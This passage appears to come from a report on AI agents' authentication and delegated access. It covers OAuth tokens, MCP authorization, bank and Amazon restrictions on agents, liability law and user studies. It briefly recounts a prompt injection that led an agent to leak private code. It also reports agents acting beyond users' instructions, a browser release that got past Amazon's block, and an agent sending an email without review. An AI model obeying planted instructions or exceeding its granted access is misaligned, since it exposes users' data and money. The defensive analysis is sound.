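2. She logs in on the utility's own page, with a passkey if the utility accepts them. The agent's software doesn't handle her login.
3. The page shows her what the software has requested, and she agrees or refuses.
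4. If she agrees, the utility sends her browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code.
5. The software sends the code directly to the utility, which checks it and returns an access token.
6. The software attaches the token to each request for data, and the utility checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

Using a code in step 4 keeps the token out of the browser, where someone else might see it. A thief could still intercept the code, so OAuth has a further check called PKCE. The software makes up a random secret at the start and sends the utility only a hash of it. It must later provide the secret itself to exchange the code for a token.

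*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, requires PKCE for apps that can't keep a permanent secret of their own, such as those on a user's computer. It also bans an older OAuth method in which users typed their passwords into the app, partly because it trained people to enter passwords in the wrong places.

Access tokens often expire quickly. For longer jobs, the utility may also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for a new access token without involving the user. This lets an overnight task continue while she sleeps, whereas a request to take over or scan her fingerprint would stall it.

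The utility can later cancel this agent's access without affecting her password or other apps. Oracle's *Opower Platform Supports Green Button Connect Integration* describes a system for utilities in which a customer service representative can also cancel access on a customer's behalf. Cancelling may not take effect immediately. Some access tokens contain their own permissions and a signature, and a server that checks only the signature could keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires.

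The consent page also needs some protection from the agent. If the agent controls a browser in which the account holder is already signed in to the utility, it could presumably press "Allow" itself. So the agent company would have to hand control of the page to her, much as in a takeover.

### What a thief could do with the agent's token

Suppose the utility offers a token that expires after an hour and lets an agent read the household's tariff and electricity use but not change the plan. Someone who steals it from a log halfway through that hour has 30 minutes to read the same data. That could still do harm, because hourly readings can show when a house is usually empty. But the thief can't change the plan or get into the rest of the account.

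| What the thief has | What the thief can do | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Access token for tariff and use | Read those data | After an hour at most |
| Refresh token with the same scope | Keep getting new access tokens, unless the utility ties the refresh token to the agent's software | When it expires or the utility cancels it |
| Session cookie | Use most of the account, including switching the plan | When the session ends |
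| Password | Log in as the user, if the account has no second factor | When she changes it |

A stolen refresh token is more serious than a stolen access token because it can stay valid much longer. For apps that can't keep a permanent secret, Lodderstedt and colleagues require services either to tie the refresh token to the app or to replace it after each use. The utility doesn't need to issue a refresh token for a yearly tariff comparison.

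Some North American utilities already offer something close to this token through Green Button Connect, a standard for sharing energy data with outside companies. National Grid's *Green Button Connect*, for example, lets customers connect their accounts to companies that can analyse their energy use and costs.

The Green Button standard uses OAuth, and Green Button Alliance's *How The Green Button API Initiative Takes Advantage of OAuth's Scope Parameter* explains how the scopes work. A utility can offer electricity readings, gas readings or cost summaries separately, and state how far back the data go. None of the functions on the alliance's list switches a customer's tariff. In a presentation for NIST, Wollman (2016) describes short-lived tokens under a long-lived authorization. A customer who wants a single comparison may therefore still have to withdraw her consent afterwards.

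Few customers could check one of these scopes in its raw form. One of the alliance's examples, on a page it is revising, is described as covering 13 months of history but gives the length as 94,608,000 seconds, which is three years. Customers have to trust the consent page to put the scope into plain words accurately.

The data an agent could get depends on the household's state. The *Compendium of Standards and Requirements for Utility Customer Energy Data Access*, published by NARUC, the association of US utility regulators, compares state rules as of September 2025. In California, the shared data include billing information, the customer's tariff and 48 months of readings. Texas shares 24 months of readings but no billing data, so a customer there would have to tell the agent which plan she is on. Texas also handles authorization without OAuth.

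### What OAuth leaves open for agents

A token can't be narrower than the scopes the service offers. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 incident on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Someone planted instructions in a public discussion, and an agent that read them copied material from private projects into a public one. The agent's token covered every project the user could reach. A utility company that offered only one scope, "manage account", would leave a household open to the same kind of attack.

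*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, warns that unmodified OAuth tends to leave an agent either reusing the user's own token or holding a permanent key with very broad permissions.

Even a token with a narrow scope doesn't specify what the access is for. Dissanayaka (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that the user consents once, and the agent may then make hundreds of requests that she never pictured. Her electricity company would accept a token for reading her usage data whether the agent was comparing tariffs or had been tricked into sending the data to a stranger.

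OAuth tokens, too, can be used by anyone who holds them, unless the service adds protection. Ganesan describes malicious software packages that collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025. One protection, called DPoP, makes the software using the token prove with each request that it holds a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key. DPoP resembles Google's method for tying cookies to a device. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend such protection but don't require it for access tokens.

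Finally, OAuth lets the utility identify which software is making a request, which is an improvement on a shared cookie, but it doesn't record what the user asked for. This omission matters more when one agent passes part of a job to another. *AI Identity* found no widely deployed type of token that would let a service verify the whole chain back to the person who started the job.

### Putting the user's instructions in the token

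South and colleagues propose to fill this gap by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard that lets a service confirm who a user is. The account holder would first register her agent with the company that confirms her identity. The agent would then carry three tokens. One identifies her, and another identifies the agent and can list its limitations. The third is a delegation token, which she signs. It refers to the other two, states what the agent may do for her, and has an expiry time or a way for services to check whether she has cancelled it.

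The utility could then confirm that this agent was working for this customer and check what limits applied. The delegation token could also include a summary of the task. If the summary mentioned only a comparison, a request to switch the plan would look suspicious.

South and colleagues want users to be able to write an agent's limits in ordinary language. A language model would turn them into precise rules, the user would check the rules, and conventional software would enforce them. In their example, a user lets an agent work on the folders for "projectAlpha" but not on financial folders, and the model writes a rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023".

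This division of work is sensible because a planted instruction can't change how conventional software behaves. But the model could overlook a financial folder with an unclear name, and the user might not notice. South and colleagues leave testing this step to future work. To limit approval prompts, they suggest asking only about rare or sensitive actions.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard fields for describing an agent and the chain of people and agents that gave it authority. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Binding Agent ID* that a key proves only that somebody has it, not who is operating the agent or whether someone has altered its code. They built a prototype that checks the owner's biometrics and produces a mathematical proof of which program is running. The prototype relies on a blockchain, which seems far more than a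 utility would need to show a customer her tariff.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. A utility company could run an MCP server with functions such as "read my usage" and "list tariffs", and any compatible agent could use them without clicking through web pages. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the July revision of the standard, sets out how to protect such a server with OAuth.

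The rules cover agents and utilities that have never dealt with each other. The agent's software sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a document that names the login server. The software can identify itself by giving a web address that hosts a description of its maker, so nobody has to register the software in advance. The utility can still turn it away. Otherwise, the account holder logs in and consents as in any OAuth login.

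The software also has to name the server it wants the token for, and a server must reject any token meant for a different server. Without these rules, a dishonest tariff comparison service that received an agent's token might be able to use it at the utility.

If an agent with a read-only token tries to switch the plan, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. The software can then send the account holder back to the consent page to request that scope. The utility's server issues the refusal, so it works even if someone has tricked the agent into not asking her. Google's and OpenAI's confirmation prompts, by contrast, depend on the agent's own software.

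The Agentic AI Foundation, which supports the protocol, says that agents may work for long periods and need more permissions as they learn about a task. Under the July revision, the software should therefore keep its earlier scopes when it requests new ones. This saves the user from approving the same access twice, but an agent on a long task can end up with far more access than its next step needs. Dissanayaka, who promotes the standard, calls the procedure "human-clicked OAuth stretched over an autonomous caller". OAuth can show that the user granted access, but the agent's software still has to check that the request fits what the user wanted.

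Authorization is optional in MCP, and in 2025 few servers used OAuth. Ganesan cites an analysis by the security company Astrix of 5,205 open-source MCP servers. It found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth. With a fixed key, the user doesn't have to share her password, but the key may work for years and give access to far more than the task requires. The analysis predates the July revision, so the share using OAuth may have grown.

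### The FIDO Alliance's work on agents

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced on 28 April that it would develop standards for agents. Its chief executive, Shikiar, argues that every login on the internet is built on the assumption that a person is at the keyboard, which is not true of agents. He compares this to the early spread of passwords, which became universal before anyone had agreed on a safer alternative.

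A new working group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is looking for a phishing-resistant way for users to authorise an agent's actions without exposing their credentials. It also wants services to be able to check that an agent is working for a signed-in user and within the limits that user set. On the utility errand, the account holder could then approve "read my tariff" with her passkey, and the utility could verify her approval.

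The alliance's payments group, led by Mastercard and Visa, is working on purchases, starting from two existing designs. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, covers how a user delegates a purchase and how others can verify that she authorised it. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, creates a record of the user's intentions that everyone involved in a payment can rely on. Such a record would matter if an agent signed the household up with a new supplier and the account holder later disputed the contract.

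The alliance gave no date for a finished standard. Its members include companies that make agents, password managers and payment systems, so they have commercial reasons to make agents easier to use. But companies are more likely to adopt a standard they helped write.

### Keys that an agent can use but not copy

Passkeys meet many of the requirements for an agent's credential, but a person normally has to be present at each login. Ganesan proposes a counterpart for agents, the Agent Authenticator, which is a separate program outside the agent's control. It keeps a private key for each service in secure hardware. The agent can ask the program to sign in but never receives the key.

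The user sets the agent's limits in advance by signing a mandate with her own passkey. For the utility errand, the mandate would name the agent's key and the utility, let the agent read the tariff and usage, and set an expiry date. It could also list switching plans as needing fresh approval. If the agent then tried to switch, she would see a description of that change on her phone. Her approval would cover only that change, and nobody could reuse it for another.

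The software that runs the agent takes the website's address from the live connection, so the language model cannot influence it. If the model mistakes an imitation site for the utility's, the program has no key for the imitation site's address. After a successful login, the utility issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key. The program also signs a record of every action it allows or refuses, and links the records so that removing one can be detected.

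The design is meant to address broad permissions, stolen tokens and missing records together, but Ganesan hasn't built a full version, and the security analysis is informal. An attacker with administrator access to the user's computer could defeat part of the protection, because most desktop systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. The agent could still do harm within its mandate, for example by passing on the usage data.

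Services such as the utility would also need to check the mandate, the signature and any approval before issuing a token. Ganesan tries to reduce this work by building on OAuth and MCP, but that would help little if the utility supported neither.

| Method | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth | In wide use; a published standard since 2012 |
| Tokens tied to a key (DPoP) | Published standard; optional |
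| Green Button Connect | In use at some North American utilities |
| MCP authorization | Published and in use; optional |
| FIDO standards for agents | Work began in April 2026 |
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | Existing designs that FIDO is developing into standards |
| Authenticated delegation | Research proposal from 2025 |
| Agent Authenticator | Design from November 2026, not yet built |

### Sites that offer no such interface

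The main objection to this view is that many websites have only a login page for people. An agent with a cloud browser can try to log in to any of them today, but it can't use a limited token until the service builds support for one.

This kind of access can spread slowly, as it has among energy companies. In *A Review of Green Button's 1st Year in Ontario*, Mission:data, a group that tracks access to energy data, counted only 27 US utilities required to offer Green Button Connect. Some others offer it voluntarily, so that figure understates how many have it. Ontario's rules covered about 57 utilities, but a mandate doesn't guarantee a good service, and Mission:data found incorrect data there a year after the deadline.

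UtilityAPI (2026), which runs data-sharing platforms for more than 20 North American utilities, told Pennsylvania's regulator that differences in the quality of such platforms have strongly affected how much customers use them. The company wants the state to require these platforms, which would probably bring it more business. But it also cites evidence that utilities can benefit. Con Edison in New York reported saving at least $1.4 million in operating costs when it used its electronic tools to pull data for over 70,000 customers.

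Even where a platform exists, the agent's maker may have to qualify to use it. Connecticut requires outside companies to show that they can connect securely, provide a federal tax number and follow a privacy code. Colorado sets no such conditions, so someone who built her own agent at home could find it easier to use there.

The U.S. Senate's *Access to Consumer Energy Information Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have federal agencies write model rules for the states. Under these rules, utilities would make at least 24 months of usage data, along with prices and billing details, available to anyone the customer chose, at no extra charge. The rules would be guidelines, so states could choose not to adopt them.

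Supporters can reply that agents don't need every site to change at once. For services without a suitable interface, Ganesan suggests a broker, a program that obtains an older kind of token and uses it without showing it to the model. *AI Identity* describes a similar arrangement, where a vault holds the credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them. This hides the credential from the model, but only the broker enforces the limits. If the broker's credential gives full access to the utility account, an attacker who steals it gets the same access, and the utility has no reason to refuse.

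For the yearly tariff comparison, the agent may not need a token. Some utilities that don't offer Green Button Connect have "Download My Data", which lets customers save their usage as a file. The account holder could give the agent that file instead of copying figures from a bill. UtilityAPI considers this inadequate for continuous data sharing, but a yearly download takes her a few minutes and creates no token that someone could steal or that she would have to cancel.

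## The view that the service should decide whether agents may sign in

A service can turn an agent away however the account holder arranges the login, and some services think this decision should be theirs. They argue that a customer's permission isn't enough to admit software they haven't checked, because they run the computers and often pay when someone misuses an account.

Banks have the strongest reason to hold this view, because an agent signed in to a bank account may be able to move money. US law limits how much customers can lose to unauthorised transfers, and banks usually have to cover the rest. To limit its losses, a bank has to work out whether each login comes from the customer, an agent doing what she asked, an agent following a planted instruction, or a thief. All four can use the same password and receive the same kind of session cookie.

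### What banks found in customers' accounts

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* on 22 October that major US banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts. Customers had generally given these agents their logins, but the banks still regarded the access as unauthorised because most of them require customers to log in themselves. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said that in many cases customers had simply given a login to an agent their bank hadn't had a chance to vet.

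Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. The evidence for this more alarming claim is thin. Mills relies on unnamed sources and doesn't say how many agents did this, what they did or whether anyone lost money. EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026) notes that Axios didn't identify the banks that knew of unauthorised access and Reuters hadn't confirmed the account.

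A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms," but unnamed sources said it had begun blocking outside agents. Both can be true, since a bank may block agents as a precaution.

The claim about independent action is also hard to check because the banks have difficulty recognising agents. One executive said their bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to tell an agent the customer had authorised from one that had got into the account without permission. Such a bank can see an odd transfer but may not know whether the customer asked for it.

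Several banks have made their policies on AI agents public. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said on 13 October that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes similar restrictions at those two banks.

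| Bank | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks outside agents until its own tools for protecting customers are ready |
| Citi | Doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions; customers can share read-only data with certain providers |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments they authorise |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking outside agents, according to unnamed sources |

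A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, told Mills that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. That rule doesn't clearly cover an agent working in a browser where the customer has already signed in, because the customer hasn't given the agent a password. Citi's policy is clearer because it also bans transactions.

Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. Agent companies already promise confirmation prompts for payments, but those depend on the agent's own software. A bank could itself send an approval request to the customer's phone and refuse the payment if she didn't answer.

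### The banks' interest in keeping deposits

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move idle cash from a checking account to somewhere that pays more interest. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, puts the average rate on US checking accounts at 0.1% and says agents could move money into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%.

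JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The report estimates that paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. US banks have told regulators about the risk of losing deposits this way.

The security concerns still hold, because a planted instruction could send the same money to a thief. But a ban on all transactions also protects the bank's cheap deposits, so the customer's interests alone may not explain how broad the ban is. JPMorgan says its block will last only until its own tools are ready. Those tools will give some indication of how much the deposits mattered, depending on whether they let an agent move savings to a rival bank with the customer's approval.

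### Read-only access and the example of budgeting apps

Most banks have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it, according to Mills. This access lets an agent see financial information but not act in the account.

Banks had a similar dispute with budgeting apps. Early apps such as Mint asked customers for their bank passwords, logged in as them and copied balances and transactions from the web pages, a method known as screen scraping.

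Many large banks have since built data-sharing interfaces, usually with OAuth, so a customer can choose which accounts to share without giving the app her password. Mills cites Quicken as an example of an app that already has read-only access from banks.

The older method hasn't disappeared. EconoTimes also reported that JPMorgan had blocked some services that relied on shared credentials and let agents move money.

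Read-only access suits a budgeting app better than an agent. A budgeting app mainly shows people where their money went, whereas many people also want an agent to pay their bills. With read-only access, an agent could tell a customer that her savings would earn more elsewhere, but she would have to move them herself. Read-only access is enough for comparing electricity tariffs, and the utilities that offer Green Button Connect already provide it.

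An agent with read-only access to a year of transactions can still leak them. The bank also still decides which agents get this access. Citi allows sharing only with certain providers, which may not include the agent a customer uses.

### Who pays when a customer has shared her password

In the United States, the main legal source is Regulation E, the federal rule that implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. If a thief steals a customer's password and she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, she loses at most $50. If she waits longer, she can lose up to $500, or more if she doesn't report transfers within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing them.

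These limits protect her only against unauthorised transfers. Regulation E's definition excludes transfers by someone she gave her card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable even if the person, such as a relative or co-worker, does more than she allowed.

Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank password to pay a $90 bill, and the agent pays $900. Under this rule, she probably can't make the bank refund the difference. She could ask the recipient to return it or make a claim against the agent's maker. But Google, for example, tells users that they are responsible for its agent's mistakes.

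Regulation E wasn't written with AI agents in mind, and it defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A bank could argue that the customer must bear the loss, either because she gave her password to the company that runs the agent or because the agent is only a tool and she made the transfer herself.

However, the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it obtained the customer's access by fraud or robbery, so a customer who types her password into a fake bank page is still protected. A customer whose password leaks from an agent company's logs should be protected too, since she never gave it to the thief.

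The outcome is less clear when a planted instruction makes an agent send money to a stranger. The stranger never had the password, and the agent that made the transfer had it with the customer's consent. The bank's terms can't remove the customer's statutory protection, because the Act doesn't let customers sign it away. But the terms also don't settle whether the transfer was authorised. Albu reports that officials think the law may need clarifying on how customers authorise agents and who is liable when something goes wrong.

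24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026) reproduces a social media post according to which Dimon warned that responsibility for misuse could shift. The warning is roughly right for an agent's mistakes, but too broad if misuse includes theft.

It also weakens the banks' argument about fraud losses, because the customer would often pay for an agent's mistake. But if she disputes a transfer, the Act requires the bank to prove that it was authorised. A bank that can't tell a customer from her agent, or from a thief, may struggle to prove this and have to cover the loss.

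### How a website can recognise an agent

A service that wants to admit some agents and refuse others needs a reliable way to identify them. A program can put any name on its requests, so a label alone proves little. Web Bot Auth solves this with signatures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes how ChatGPT's cloud browser uses it. On the tariff errand, it would work like this:

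1. The cloud browser signs its request to the utility's website with a private key.
2. It attaches the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address chatgpt.com as the signer.
3. The utility's server, or a security company that filters its traffic, gets the matching public key from a published page on chatgpt.com.
4. It checks the signature with that key. If the signature is valid, the request came from ChatGPT, and the utility can apply its own rule for that agent.

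Many websites wouldn't have to build this themselves. Cloudflare and Akamai, which filter traffic for websites, check the signatures automatically, and site owners can set a rule for ChatGPT. On Vercel, which hosts websites, owners don't have to change any settings to let the cloud browser in.

A valid signature shows which company's agent sent the request, but not who asked for the task or what that person agreed to. If the account holder asks for a comparison and the agent then follows a planted instruction to switch her plan, both requests carry a valid signature. To check her consent, the utility would need something more, such as the delegation token that South and colleagues propose.

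Signing also depends on the agent's maker wanting the agent to be recognised. If websites use signatures mainly to block agents, an honest agent gets less access than one that passes for a person. A bank that refuses every agent therefore gives makers little reason to sign, but it could give them one by offering signed agents read-only access.

Signatures are also harder to use when the agent works in the user's own browser. The requests come from the user's computer, and if a company put its private key on every customer's machine, someone would presumably copy it. Amazon's lawsuit over Comet involves an agent of this kind.

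### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, argues that users may choose the software that acts for them. Comet's built-in agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon in a customer's account. Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop this, and Perplexity called the demand a threat to user choice, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

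Amazon's complaint says the company had told Perplexity that agents must act openly in its store and that Comet wasn't allowed there. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and that Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. Amazon sued in November.

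The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation or exceeded its authorisation, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

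Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could shut out another company even though users had willingly given that company their passwords. Continuing to use the platform after a letter telling the company to stop counted as unauthorised access, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

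In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney agreed that Amazon was likely to win and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept Comet out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) says she did so because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

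On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. They held that the Assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon, as any browser does. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. The judges decided that Perplexity doesn't enter Amazon's servers just by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

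They also worried that if letting an agent into an account could break a hacking law, people who used one might be committing a crime. They added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but the court refused on 10 September, which left the August ruling in place.

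### What the ruling leaves services free to do

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as limiting their ruling to the meaning of "access" in the hacking law and to the facts before them. The ruling therefore doesn't establish a right to use any agent anywhere, and the judges didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws.

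That reasoning may not cover cloud browsers. When ChatGPT's cloud browser opens the utility's website, a computer on OpenAI's side requests the page, so OpenAI's part in the access is more direct than Perplexity's was. A court could still say that the customer enters the account with OpenAI's tool, but not that the request came from her own computer. Eric Goldman, a law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy's post appeared, expects courts to look closely at what each company does for its users, but says nobody yet knows where they will draw the line.

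The judges also said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon did so on 20 September, when it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that customers saw a message saying an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity, relying on contract law and accusing the company of misleading the appeals court.

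Amazon said that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that passwords go into secure storage that Muse can use without seeing them. Both statements can be true, because Amazon objects to another company keeping the passwords, even if the agent can't read them.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity compares its agent to Safari filling in an address at checkout. The Ninth Circuit didn't choose between comparisons of this kind, and neither fits well. A delivery app sells the restaurant's food to its own customers, while Perplexity's agent works in an account the shopper already has. The agent also differs from Safari because it can choose what to buy.

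As with the banks, the service has a financial interest in the decision. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Perplexity had earlier accused Amazon of trying to stop people from avoiding its advertising.

The service could also bring a contract claim against the customer, because she accepted the terms. Goldman worries that if websites set more rules like this, people could accidentally get into legal trouble unless they check their permission for every service they use.

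If the utility's terms barred agents, the account holder could presumably lose her online access for sending one to compare tariffs. The utility would have a weaker case for such a rule than a bank has for blocking payments. An agent that only reads a tariff can't empty an account, and an electricity company has a commercial reason to block software that might recommend a cheaper supplier.

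## Whether users want control of the login step, and why

OpenAI, 1Password and the banks have each based their rules on what they think users want, or should want. OpenAI had users type the password themselves, 1Password asks them to approve its use, and some banks want them to keep agents out for now. There is some evidence of what users prefer, but most of it comes from studies of agents in general, where the login was a side issue.

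A user who wants control of the login may want to decide whether the agent gets into the account, log in herself, or supervise what the agent does afterwards. These wishes don't always go together. For instance, a user who approves a login with her fingerprint makes the decision without typing anything. People in these studies often wanted a say in what the agent did, especially before it did something serious. There is much less evidence that they wanted to type the password themselves.

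### When the agent asks, and when it doesn't

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people try Operator or Manus. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. In hour-long video calls, participants thought aloud while working on two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

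None of these tasks obviously needs an account, but Operator tried to make the slides in Google Slides and repeatedly asked people to take over the browser and sign in. They hadn't expected this and didn't like it. One person had assumed Operator could make slides by itself, and wanted to see an outline and some designs before logging in to anything.

Some participants also misunderstood the request and thought they had to make the slides themselves, when they only had to sign in and hand the browser back to Operator. "You're throwing the job back at me," one complained. The request came before Operator had produced anything, which made this worse.

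Another participant objected to the access itself: "I don't particularly want to give it my Google account information." A takeover is meant to keep the password from the agent, so this person may have misunderstood how the login worked, or may have understood it and still not wanted an agent in their Google account.

Shome and colleagues set out to find problems rather than measure how common they were, so their study can't show what share of users would refuse to sign in. Participants may also have been more careful than usual because the researchers were recording the screen. But when an agent got stuck, some participants tried to switch to tools that needed fewer logins, which suggests they saw the login as an obstacle.

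Operator scored 69.8 out of 100 for usability on the slides task, against 88.8 for holiday planning. Login requests may have contributed to the lower score, but Operator also froze on some presentation sites, often without an error message. Manus scored 90.6 on the same task and made richer slides. The scores don't measure how much of the difference came from logins.

A participant in another study had the opposite complaint, that the agent had logged in without asking. For *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people to design an agent for a coffee chain's website. The participants, who included software engineers, project managers and a designer, tested their designs on the real site, in a real account with payment details attached. Only two had used an agent before.

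One participant watched the agent enter a password to make a purchase. "It just entered it for me," the participant said, calling this "definitely not the most comfortable thing". Because the agent entered the password to make the purchase, it's hard to say which caused the discomfort. Participants worked remotely on the researcher's screen, apparently in an account that wasn't theirs, so they may have worried less than they would about their own money.

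In an earlier part of the project, Liang and colleagues interviewed 12 other people about what an agent should be able to do. Two mentioned entering passwords, which the researchers grouped with payments, deleting photos and sharing documents as higher-risk actions. But one of the 12 found it tiresome to keep repeating personal information.

One of the 14 designers liked to know exactly what an agent was going to do, so they built one that asked the user for a lot of input. After running it, they decided it was "too much work for the user". They might never have found this out by only answering a questionnaire.

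### What experienced users worry about

For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who knew agents such as Manus, Operator or Claude's computer-use tool. The group was narrow, with 14 men and one woman, all graduates.

Many of them worried that an agent could pick up their account details and passwords from the screen, particularly during a login. One imagined that an attacker could take control of the browser, which would open the email account automatically, and send the account's contents elsewhere. Another wanted to oversee anything involving a payment.

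The users didn't want to supervise everything, however. At least one wanted to bypass the login and didn't want anyone or anything monitoring it. It isn't clear whether this person wanted to protect the password or just avoid a chore. Either way, autofill with approval would suit this person better than a takeover.

Several users had found their own ways to limit what an agent could reach. They used private browsing windows, ran the agent in an isolated environment, gave it invented data or cleared old sessions from the browser. One wanted separate accounts for the agent. Users can set up these measures before the agent starts, so they don't have to watch it. The logged-out mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser served a similar purpose.

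Zhang and colleagues then built PrivWeb, a tool that hides personal information on a web page before the agent reads it. It hides details that are less sensitive, such as a name or address, and shows a notice without interrupting. It pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or deny access to financial information, ID numbers, email addresses and online identities.

Fourteen people compared PrivWeb with a version that only notified them and one that neither notified nor prompted them, using each for travel, shopping, entertainment and looking things up. With PrivWeb, they felt their privacy was at less risk and were more satisfied overall, and the prompts didn't seem to require extra mental effort. This suggests that people will accept interruptions if they are few and concern something that matters.

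The result is about what an agent may read, though, not whether it may log in. Participants were also rating how safe they felt, and some of that feeling may have been unjustified, because the language model that PrivWeb uses was only 71% accurate on online identities in a separate technical test.

### An email that couldn't be taken back

The clearest evidence that people want an agent to ask before acting comes from a task that involved no login. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five tasks with invented files and a test email account. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, among other things.

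| Task | Trust in the agent | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 commented on this, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. One admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but wishes it hadn't acted without permission.

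The researchers had classified the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, yet students felt little need for the agent to ask first. The agent only told them which file to submit, so they could check the answer before doing anything. An email, by contrast, reaches someone else immediately and can't be recalled. The researchers suspect this combination mattered more than the stakes.

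The paper also acknowledges that the two tasks differed in several ways. Students rated the agent's success lowest on the email task, with an average of 3.70, so some of the lost trust may reflect a poorer result.

If the pattern holds for household tasks, the account holder should care more about a change of tariff than about the login. She can end a session by logging out, but the supplier may hold her to the new tariff. This is a reason to put the strictest check on the tariff change, although she can't undo a password leak either, only change the password.

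After the tasks, nearly all the students wanted to approve important actions, with an average agreement of 4.60 out of 5. They agreed less strongly that they would feel hesitant to use the agent with their real personal accounts, with an average of 3.85. Their answers to this question also varied much more, even though the group was small and similar.

### What the surveys asked

Small studies like these can reveal a reason but not how common it is. The largest relevant survey of agent use is *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026). Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults who had used AI before answered questions about everyday tasks, such as booking travel, tracking medication and managing a budget. Each person saw nine of the 45 tasks, one chosen at random from each of nine areas of life.

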